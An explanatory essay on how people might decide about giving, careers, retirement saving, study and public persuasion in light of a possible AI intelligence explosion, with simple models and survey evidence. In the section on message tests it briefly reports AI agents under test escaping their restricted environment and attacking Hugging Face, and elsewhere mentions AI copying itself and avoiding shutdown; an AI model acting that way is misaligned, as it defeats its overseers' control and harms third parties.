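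The best argument for the view concerns how small benefits add up. Reid mentions a grant of $62.6 million for nets that will protect 27 million Nigerians. At $4,500 per life saved, each person gains about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved. On a fairly optimistic estimate, the same money spent on AI safety would give everyone in the world a 1 in 160,000 chance. AI safety would then save about 50,000 lives in expectation, and the nets 14,000. But if we should help the person with the strongest individual claim, and not add up many weaker ones, the nets are better, because the chance they give each person is about 80 times larger.

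This is a moral disagreement that better forecasts won't resolve. But the view implies that we should protect one village before the whole world whenever each villager would gain slightly more than each person elsewhere, and few people still accept that once they think about vaccination or road safety. The view also counts less clearly against public spending on AI safety than against Hannah's donation, because if AI gives every person a 1% chance of dying, everyone has a strong claim that their government should act.

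Another argument rests on responsibility. Hospitals that relied on the faulty sepsis program had a duty to provide their patients with a better one, and funding alignment research would not have fulfilled it. Companies have a similar duty to people whom their products harm today. These duties don't depend on which problem is largest, so a rule for dividing effort between problems shouldn't be expected to cancel them.

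Some people think that the prospect of an intelligence explosion soon strengthens the case for helping people now. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a biologist in their thirties reasons that if superintelligence goes badly, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need their help much. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. This is a good argument for giving soon, but not for choosing health over AI safety. The biologist lacks the skills to work on AI safety but could still donate to it, and that donation might affect which outcome happens.

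### People who should not switch

People can best decide which problem to work on by comparative advantage, which means comparing what they would achieve in each field, not just how important the fields are. Suppose a unit of AI work is worth twice as much as a unit of malaria work. An epidemiologist who would produce 10 units on malaria or 4 on AI should stay in malaria, because the 4 units of AI work are worth only 8 units of malaria work. A programmer who would produce 3 units on malaria or 6 on AI should work on AI, because the 6 units are worth 12 units of malaria work. The two could therefore be right to choose different fields even if they agree completely about the intelligence explosion.

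AI safety currently needs people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its work. This strengthens the programmer's case, but a good epidemiologist may still not make a good safety researcher. The same is often true of grantmakers who know global health or farming well, because a funder could instead hire someone with years of AI experience.

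Some specialists should stay in their fields because their present work matters in a world with advanced AI. If an intelligence explosion makes it easier to engineer a disease, people who know how to detect outbreaks will be more useful in their own field than as beginners in another. The same goes for experts on nuclear weapons. Others would need so long to retrain that, if the forecasts that persuaded them to switch are right, they would finish too late to help.

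A nurse who runs vaccination rounds and has no particular talent for AI work should keep running them, even if she thinks an intelligence explosion by 2030 is more likely than not. She might replace a plan that won't produce results until 2045 with one that reaches more children next year.

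## Saving, study and work under the prospect

Anyone who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously has to decide whether to make long-term investments they may never benefit from, such as a pension, a degree or a child's college fund. The people who have thought about this longest disagree about what to do, and differences in their forecasts explain surprisingly little of the disagreement.

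### Six researchers' retirement plans

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and what they were doing about retirement. The Greek newspaper Ημέρα published the fullest summary, *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), and the Indian newspaper Mint gives the same figures.

| Researcher | Estimate | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
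| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on it |
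| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions; extinction possible | Has changed nothing |

The estimates are rough and cover different events and periods. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling any such number "a wild guess". It also reports Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, which implies a 0.01% chance of survival, a tenth of the chance he gave Business Insider.

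Still, the figures in the second column do not predict the saving decisions in the third. The two researchers with the highest figures continue to save. Soares and Mowshowitz both think disaster is more likely than not, and fairly soon, but Soares pays nothing into savings while Mowshowitz carries on almost as normal. Gleave gives the lowest figure, yet he has changed his plans and saves more.

Wealth explains some of this. *What does it do to your daily life*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, confirms that neither man pays into a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. They add that they could retire tomorrow and be fine even if the world lasted into their old age, so the choice "isn't very informative". Soares left Google in 2014 and stopped contributing about ten years ago, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added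 to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). His present view of the coming decade therefore can't have been the reason, although an earlier version of the same worry could have been. Someone with ordinary savings who copied him would be taking a much bigger risk than he does.

### How lost wages change the sums

A simple model of saving explains most of what remains. It divides life into two periods, now and later, with income y₁ now and y₂ later. The person survives to the second period with probability *p*. Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of welfare. Both periods count equally, and there is no interest. The person chooses spending c₁ and c₂ to maximise

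log c₁ + p · log c₂, where c₁ + c₂ = y₁ + y₂

At the best choice, a dollar moved from one period to the other makes no difference, which requires c₂ = p · c₁. Spending now is therefore:

c₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/(1 + p)

If income now is 1, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of survival | No later income | Half as much later | Same income later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | save 50% | save 25% | save nothing |
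| 85% | save 46% | save 19% | borrow 8% |
| 50% | save 33% | save nothing | borrow 33% |
| 30% | save 23% | borrow 15% | borrow 54% |

Gleave's 15% risk puts him roughly in the second row. He would borrow a little if he expected to keep his salary, but he should save nearly half of what he earns now if he expects to lose it to AI. The difference is 54 percentage points. By comparison, cutting the chance of survival from 85% to 50% lowers saving by only 13 points when there is no later income. So for someone who fears for their job, lost wages can easily affect saving more than the risk of death does.

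Soares, by contrast, doesn't expect mass unemployment first, and Mint's *I don't save for retirement now* quotes his joke that everyone will be "at full employment the moment before we're all killed off". With a steady income and a 50% chance of survival, he should want to borrow. People often ask him why, if he means what he says, he doesn't take out an enormous thirty-year loan. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that no bank would lend to people who expect to be dead when the loan falls due, and that he and Yudkowsky won't lie to get one. A person who wants to borrow but can't will save nothing.

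Yampolskiy's choice is harder to justify by his stated reason, that a 0.1% chance of survival remains and he would prefer not to be poor in that case. With *p* at 0.001 and no later income, under the formula he would save 0.1% of his income, not the maximum. But his 99.9% risk estimate covers a century, so his chance of reaching retirement could be far better than one in a thousand. He also predicts unemployment of up to 99% within about five years, according to Fortune (2025), which gives him Gleave's reason to save. And he can save the maximum without giving up much that he wants.

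Logarithmic utility may also understate how much people dislike being poor. The more they dislike it, the less their estimate of doom should affect what they save. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1 in Jones's work on growth and extinction. If γ is 3, a person with no later income and a 50% chance of survival saves 44% instead of 33%. Even with Yampolskiy's 0.1% chance of survival, the share saved rises to 9%.

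(The psychologist Paul Bloom once asked a computer science professor who put extinction within ten years at 99% whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes Bloom's account, in which the professor dodged the question. He could have answered it. Someone can sincerely expect to die and still put money aside for the case in which they don't.)

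Elon Musk also tells people not to bother saving, but for the opposite reason. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports his view that retirement savings may be unnecessary in 10 to 20 years because AI and robots will make goods so cheap and incomes so high. Musk's future has the same effect in the model as Soares's, because *p* is the chance that a saved dollar will be useful, and a dollar is useless both to the dead and to people who already have everything. Savings matter most if AI instead makes its owners rich and everyone else unemployed. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports a similar objection to Musk from Olivia Mitchell of Wharton's pension research centre, who said that nothing guarantees the new wealth will reach everybody.

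Hannah can put all three futures into one calculation. Her middle mixture gives a 56% chance of an explosion by 2050, when she will be 60. Suppose that in half of those cases death or abundance makes her savings useless, and in the other half her wages vanish and she has only her savings. Without an explosion, she expects social security and part-time work to provide half her present income. Under the model, she should save 31% of her income, compared with 25% if she ruled out an explosion, even though she thinks there is a 28% chance that the money will do her no good. Both savings rates are too high for most people, because the model makes retirement as long as a working life. The direction of the change is more useful than the rates, but it would reverse if she thought that an explosion would nearly always end in death or abundance.

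### Where to keep the money

A person who expects upheaval within ten years might save but refuse to lock the money away until they are 60. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he did not use a 401(k) because he thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted money he could reach.

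American retirement accounts are more flexible than he implied. Savers pay into a Roth account from already-taxed income, and the growth is then tax-free. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argues that such an account beats ordinary savings even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, since the upfront tax is the same and the saver can withdraw the money at any time. This is true of the money paid in, but withdrawing the growth early can incur tax and a penalty. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another contributor explains that people with a workplace Roth account can often move it into a personal one before withdrawing, if their employer allows it. So Hannah can use the tax advantage and still have access to most of her money in 2030.

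What to buy with the money is less clear. Ημέρα lists some of Gleave's holdings: CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, and a fund of semiconductor companies. About half his portfolio stays in global index funds. He reasons that if AI disappoints, he will lose money but have many working years to earn it back. If AI succeeds and takes his job, the shares should have risen by the time he needs them to make up for his lost salary.

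One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter would do nearly the reverse. They think retirement money is mainly for the futures in which AI neither kills people nor transforms the economy for decades, and they worry that even index funds are turning into a bet on AI. Gleave's approach seems better for a young person whose job AI could do, because they would still have their salary in a slump. It suits a 60-year-old much less, because they have few years of salary left to make up a loss. The insurance also doesn't always pay, since an AI system could take Hannah's job while competition wipes out the profits of the companies whose shares she bought.

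Savings also give people more freedom before retirement. A contributor to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* is saving enough never to need to work again, and can think of little to buy in 2026 that would improve their life. For someone who wants to work on AI risk, having a year's expenses in savings now may be worth more than a larger sum in 2050, because it would let them take an unpaid post or leave an employer they no longer trust. Hannah's $60,000 would cover most of a year without her salary.

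### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia when he took a gap year in autumn 2022 to work at the Center for AI Safety. A few months later he told Marketplace that he didn't expect to go back. A colleague who shared his office had left Stanford for similar reasons.

Clymer gave two reasons for leaving, and the second is stronger. The first was that AI would probably replace most jobs within two decades, so two more years of study would be a waste. But if jobs last another twenty years, a student who graduates after two still has eighteen to use the degree. The second was that he could help prevent a catastrophe now and might not be able to later. This is a serious reason to leave if he was right about the time available and had something useful to do with it.

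Suppose a student has two years left, and that human work stops mattering *T* years from now. Leaving gives *T* years of work. Finishing gives T − 2 years, each of them *k* times as productive, so finishing is better when

k > T/(T − 2)

To be worth finishing, the degree has to double the student's productivity if *T* is 4, raise it by 25% if *T* is 10, and raise it by about 7% if *T* is 30. A student who gives a 34% chance to four years and a 66% chance to twenty should finish if the degree adds more than 16%, because the twenty-year case accounts for most of their expected working years.

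The case for acting soon therefore depends on the early years mattering more. If a year of work before an early explosion does five times as much good as a year in the slower future, the same student should finish the degree only if it adds more than 31%. The factor of five is a guess, and its size is the main point of disagreement between the two sides. People who expect an explosion soon say that whoever is already in the field will shape it. People who favour building skills reply that a 20-year-old who knows little will not shape it much, however early they arrive.

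The calculation overstates the case for study by assuming that people who leave learn nothing at work. Someone who joins a good research group may learn more in two years there than in lectures. Clymer had a place in such a group before he decided not to return, but a student who leaves without an offer loses the degree and may not gain that experience.

The subject a student chooses also matters. In Fortune, Yampolskiy gives prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI systems, as an example of a bad choice. People once recommended a four-year degree in it, and then AI systems became better at it than people. Training in a single technique is the most likely to lose its value before the student graduates. Statistics would probably stay useful for longer because somebody has to judge whether the machines' results are right, and so would a medical licence because the law still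 requires a doctor.

A student who drops out expecting an intelligence explosion that doesn't come may be shut out of some professions and will probably earn less for years, but could go back at 30. A student who stays for two more years and sees an explosion begin before graduation can't get those years back. For most students, dropping out would be the worse mistake, because they would have achieved little in those two years. Staying could be the worse mistake for someone with rare skills and a job offer.

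Parents face a similar question about college savings. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace that they had opened no college fund for their children, then aged 8 and 6, and were taking an expensive holiday instead. Hannah's son will be 18 in 2038, and her middle mixture gives a 46% chance of an explosion by the end of 2039. On her own numbers, colleges will more likely than not still exist when he is old enough to attend. If she dislikes the restrictions of a college account, she can save for him in an ordinary one.

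### Choices that are hard to undo

For personal decisions, a little arithmetic shows how much less confidence a reversible step needs. If a step gains *G* when an explosion is near and loses *L* when it isn't, it is worth taking at any credence above

L/(L + G)

Suppose a student who leaves university for good gains 1 unit of value if an explosion is near and loses 3 if it isn't. Leaving then makes sense only if the student is at least 75% confident that an explosion is near. If a gap year would gain 0.6 in the first case and lose only 0.3 in the second, about 33% confidence is enough to justify taking one. Clymer took a gap year first, which was sensible whether or not the final decision was.

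Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) gives similar advice in less mathematical terms. It mainly argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks doom is very likely and close. A normal future could still happen, and people feel better today knowing they are ready for it. Mowshowitz compares the worried with religious believers who expected Judgment Day on a particular date and often made decisions that were poor even given their beliefs. More than three years later, he puts the risk of doom at 70%, and his answers to Business Insider show that he still follows his own advice. Business Insider's other advisers were equally conventional. According to Mint, seven experts in AI and personal finance told readers in January to keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

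Pension payments are fairly easy to resume but expensive to miss. If Hannah stopped paying in $5,000 a year for ten years, then at a 5% return she would be about $63,000 short after those ten years and $125,000 short by the age of 60. She could make up part of the shortfall by saving more later, if she still had a salary. Krueger's decision not to have children is harder to make up for, because nobody can put off having children until 60 and then catch up. The decision may well be right for him, but it needs better grounds than a forecast he might revise next year.

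Some job changes are easier to reverse than others. Soares took a third of his previous salary when he moved from the technology industry to AI safety in 2014, but a programmer with his record could have gone back. Jacob Coxon's decision was harder to undo. He resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, two months before his shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Coxon had asked Soares for advice, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead, which would have left him free to quit later. Soares told an interviewer afterwards that he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored him. The reversible option is the better default, but it can be less effective, since a public resignation carries weight partly because it is hard to take back.

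The rule also improves Hannah's decision about her master's course, which would be worth twice its cost unless an explosion came by the end of 2030. On her fastest mixture, with its 57% chance of that, she would decline if she had to commit to both years. But suppose the course starts in September 2027, runs for four terms of equal cost, and lets students leave after any of them. If an explosion has begun by the end of 2027, to which her fastest mixture gives 32%, she leaves in January and has lost a quarter of the cost. Otherwise she carries on. Her expected gain is then:

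0.43 × 2 − 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 0.25 = +0.10 of the cost

If she couldn't leave partway through, the course would be a loss of 0.14. The option to leave makes it worth starting under all three of her mixtures. But the gain is small under the fastest one, and news from inside AI companies reaches the public late. If the news didn't reach her until the end of the second term, the gain would fall to 0.02. Before accepting the place, she should find out whether the university refunds the remaining fees and whether the hospitals would take her back.

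## Persuading people about the future

Hannah can decide about her course alone, but almost everything that would make an intelligence explosion safer depends on other people. Convincing them of the danger may not be enough. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. About one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else.

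It is probably too strong to say that these voters don't care about AI. A voter who can name only two issues may leave it out because paying the rent is more urgent, or because they doubt that politicians can do anything about AI. But their belief about AI seems to make almost no difference to which issues they put first, and experiments suggest the same.

### Beliefs that leave priorities unchanged

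*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports five studies run between 2022 and 2024. The median American gave a 5% chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, and the median Chinese respondent gave 15%. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent thought it would have to reach 40%. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

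The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction easier to see, and the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group, against 20% in the other. Everyone then weighed preventing extinction against problems such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.64 in the group that had considered the city and 0.54 in the other. The difference of 0.07 standard deviations is small enough to be due to chance. A sample of this size would probably have revealed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

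In another experiment, with 568 people, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most of them got the practice problems right, but their priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's (−0.69 against −0.68). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also lower, at 5% against 12%. The two control groups differed by 1.2 points on the priorities scale, far more than either lesson changed people's priorities, so the answers probably depend a lot on how researchers ask the questions.

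The median American in these studies thought 2% of the world's income goes to reducing extinction risks and wanted 11%. It is reasonable to want that increase and still rank hospitals higher. But persuaders shouldn't expect people to change their priorities just because they accept an argument about probability.

### Psychological distance

A popular explanation is that the future feels too far away. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or in other ways. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear. If the theory is right, people may treat an intelligence explosion in 2040 as a question about humanity's destiny, which gives them nothing specific to do now.

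Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, but its basic effect nearly vanished in a very large test. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues report data on 11,775 people from 78 laboratories. Participants imagined near or distant actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. In the original 1998 experiment, distance in time made answers more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a random person in the distant group gives more abstract answers than a random person in the near group about 74% of the time. In the replication, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers the figure to 52%. Distance in space and low likelihood had no detectable effect.

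Supporters of the theory dispute the result. A critical commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes it to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations. The commentary also presents a new experiment and a reanalysis of some of the data that both show an effect of distance in time. But Calderon and her colleagues cite a reanalysis of earlier experiments that put the average effect near zero after correcting for bias.

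The effect may be real under the right conditions, but it is a poor basis for a campaign. The replication measured how people describe actions, not what they do. People could also neglect the 2040s simply because they care less about later events, however concretely they picture them.

### Insensitivity to numbers

People's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower, which is like going from 5% to one in 20 million. One suggested reason is that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the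 team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. The effect is a good reason not to put much weight on the 5% and 15% that ordinary Americans and Chinese gave.

The same number can also make one listener more worried and another less. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed people single arguments for AI risk and asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. A commenter noticed that the text put the experts' estimate at around 5%. This would alarm someone who had started at zero, but many participants had started above 5%, so it gave them a reason to worry less. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, ahead of those about dangerous new agents.

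It helps to ask for the listener's own estimate before offering one. It is also fairer to give a risk as both a percentage and a "1 in" figure, such as "3%, or about 1 in 33", because the "1 in" form tends to make a risk feel larger.

### Claims that sound like fiction or religion

Some people reject the subject before they hear any numbers. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the best-known stories about AI come from science fiction. One added that being easy to talk about doesn't make a danger the greatest one.

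A claim about an intelligence explosion can resemble a film plot and still be true. But people have some reason to be suspicious, because such a claim is vivid, urgent and hard to check, as films and prophecies are. The best answer is to say what evidence would count against it, which prophets rarely do. Hannah could say that she would worry less if AI took over more and more research and the pace of progress stayed the same.

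Suspicion of this kind may explain less of the resistance than campaigners think. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that in 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. About 23% of those who gave reasons rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and only 5% said that AI could not do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

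### Forecasters who argued for months

People who know the arguments well can resist them too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters discussed the dangers facing humanity and could earn money by persuading one another. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds.

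Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on long-run questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

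Participants offered more mundane explanations for the debate's failure. One waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. Another had changed his mind in many good conversations but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. Half the specialists dropped out. The tournament therefore shows that this kind of debate failed, but it doesn't show that debate can't work.

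Events by mid-2025 had not proved either side right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive exchange, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned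 participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle. They started from different pictures of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

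The sceptics were more open to demonstrations than to theory. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Under Carlsmith's rule about predictable updating, anyone who can already foresee being frightened by such a report has a reason to be somewhat worried now.

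People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. Someone who wants a law passed may be wasting effort by trying to persuade such people that the risk is 25% rather than 1%.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

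Many critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, false information and lost jobs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this worry into two premises. The first is that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies and politicians towards future problems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the investment boom, and they argue that ChatGPT's success more simply explains both. More investment could also pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms.

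*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how news about AI affects public opinion, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Those who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

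Participants did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, their rating of the harms' impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, the strongest evidence of distraction in any of the experiments. That result was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

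Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. They can't settle whether discussion of extinction takes up time that legislators or newspapers would otherwise give to present harms, because parliamentary time is limited, while a person can rate their concern about every risk as high. Critics who worry mainly about lobbying and legislation could therefore accept all of these results.

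### Message tests before and after the Hugging Face attack

Campaigners have mostly concluded that messages about near-term harms persuade people better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that people become more concerned when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. They think stories about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the stories to their own lives. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also want a message that mobilises people.

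In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one order of topics worked with all of them: current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and these can't show how much of the reaction came from the order, the attack or the particular participants.

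Some studies report large effects from a single article or event. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. But people may misjudge how much their views have changed, or overstate it out of politeness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and discussion at Harvard about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk afterwards was 70%, and 96% thought that reducing it should be a global priority. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the 70% estimate is conditional on AI development going ahead unimpeded.

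None of these results shows that a change of opinion lasts even a month, or that it leads anyone to vote differently, give money or change jobs. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their measures, but their article reports no result for it. The evidence on behaviour is better in medicine, where only a few ways of presenting a probability, including personal stories and the "1 in X" format, have at least moderately strong evidence of changing what people do. It is unknown whether these two would work for AI, and a story about 2035 is harder to check than a story about one person's illness.

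Public awareness of existential risk from AI is growing. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on a survey of 300 Americans. The researchers were confident that awareness was rising, though they called the 24% figure itself not very meaningful. They doubted that a majority would support regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction, as opposed to job losses.

### Survival, future generations and hope

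A persuader can appeal to the listener's own survival, to the generations who might never live, or to a future worth reaching. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander preferred the first because it needs no philosophy. He added that the typical longtermist-funded biosecurity project is meant to stop a pandemic in the next 10 to 30 years, so its backers can honestly describe it as protecting their listeners.

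Seth Herd (2024) argues in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about AI should concern the near term. In his experience, people often begin by saying that AI wouldn't kill anyone, but later reveal that they don't expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. He would therefore discuss timing first, point out that experts disagree, and raise the danger only once the listener accepts that human-level AI might come soon. He also suspects that being pleasant matters more than having the perfect argument.

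The forecasters' exchange only partly supports Herd. The sceptics expected AI to displace people centuries later than the concerned group did. But they thought very capable AI was nearly certain by 2100 and still saw little danger before then, so agreeing about when such AI would arrive had not made them worried.

The best evidence on the other two appeals comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They used Parfit's comparison in a slightly different form, with no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked these in the obvious order. The researchers then asked only those people which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second means judging extinction uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers. They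 varied the story between groups, with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States:

| What participants considered | Britain: uniquely bad | United States: uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
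| A very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and infertility versions of the question made the deaths less prominent, and more people then noticed what the species would lose. In the United States, though, the effect of the infertility version was too small to rule out chance. The reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, even though it contained no new moral argument. Describing a wonderful future as well raised the share further. Oxford students answered similarly. Among them, 37% judged extinction uniquely bad when they saw only the outcomes, and 77% did when they read about the wonderful future.

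Offering hope therefore seems to work better than talking about future generations alone, but in the version that worked best, the researchers told participants that survivors would have no wars, crime or sadness, which no honest speaker can promise. Without such a description, Americans in another of the studies expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The experiments also measured a judgement about value, and Coleman and his colleagues later found that related judgements can change without a change in priorities.

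The psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave Alexander another reason to talk about hope. He agreed that a threat to survival catches the attention of most newcomers, but said that people who already accept the danger can burn out or become fatalistic, and a picture of a good future may keep them working. He guessed that many members of the public would also respond better to hope, but said somebody should test this. He also warned that the picture has to look familiar. A galaxy of digital minds appeals to readers of science fiction, but many religious and conservative people would not think it worth saving, and someone who expects an afterlife may find extinction less frightening.

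MacAskill told Alexander that longtermist and existential-risk messages were about equally popular in tests on educated members of the public. Another reader who had seen the wording disagreed, and thought two of the three most popular messages were mostly about risk. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people said how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, but that was before ChatGPT was released.

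An appeal to survival is probably the best way to start with a stranger, because they have to accept the least to agree with it. But it also depends most on how likely the danger is, since one person has little to fear from a danger that is both unlikely and distant. Near harms such as job losses attract more people, but someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs hasn't agreed to support alignment research. Starting with jobs is honest only if the speaker wants to protect them.

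### Making an honest case

Suppose Hannah wants the head of computing at her hospitals to take AI seriously. She can proceed in three steps:

1. State the probability, with the event and the date it refers to.
2. Name the strongest objection, and say what would change her mind.
3. Ask for an action that fits the evidence.

For the first step, she might say that she thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030, and that some well-informed people would say 1% and others over 70%. She should distinguish this from the chance of a disaster. If she thinks an intelligence explosion would have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, then she puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2030 at about 3%, and it would be a kind of lie to let her colleague believe it is one in three.

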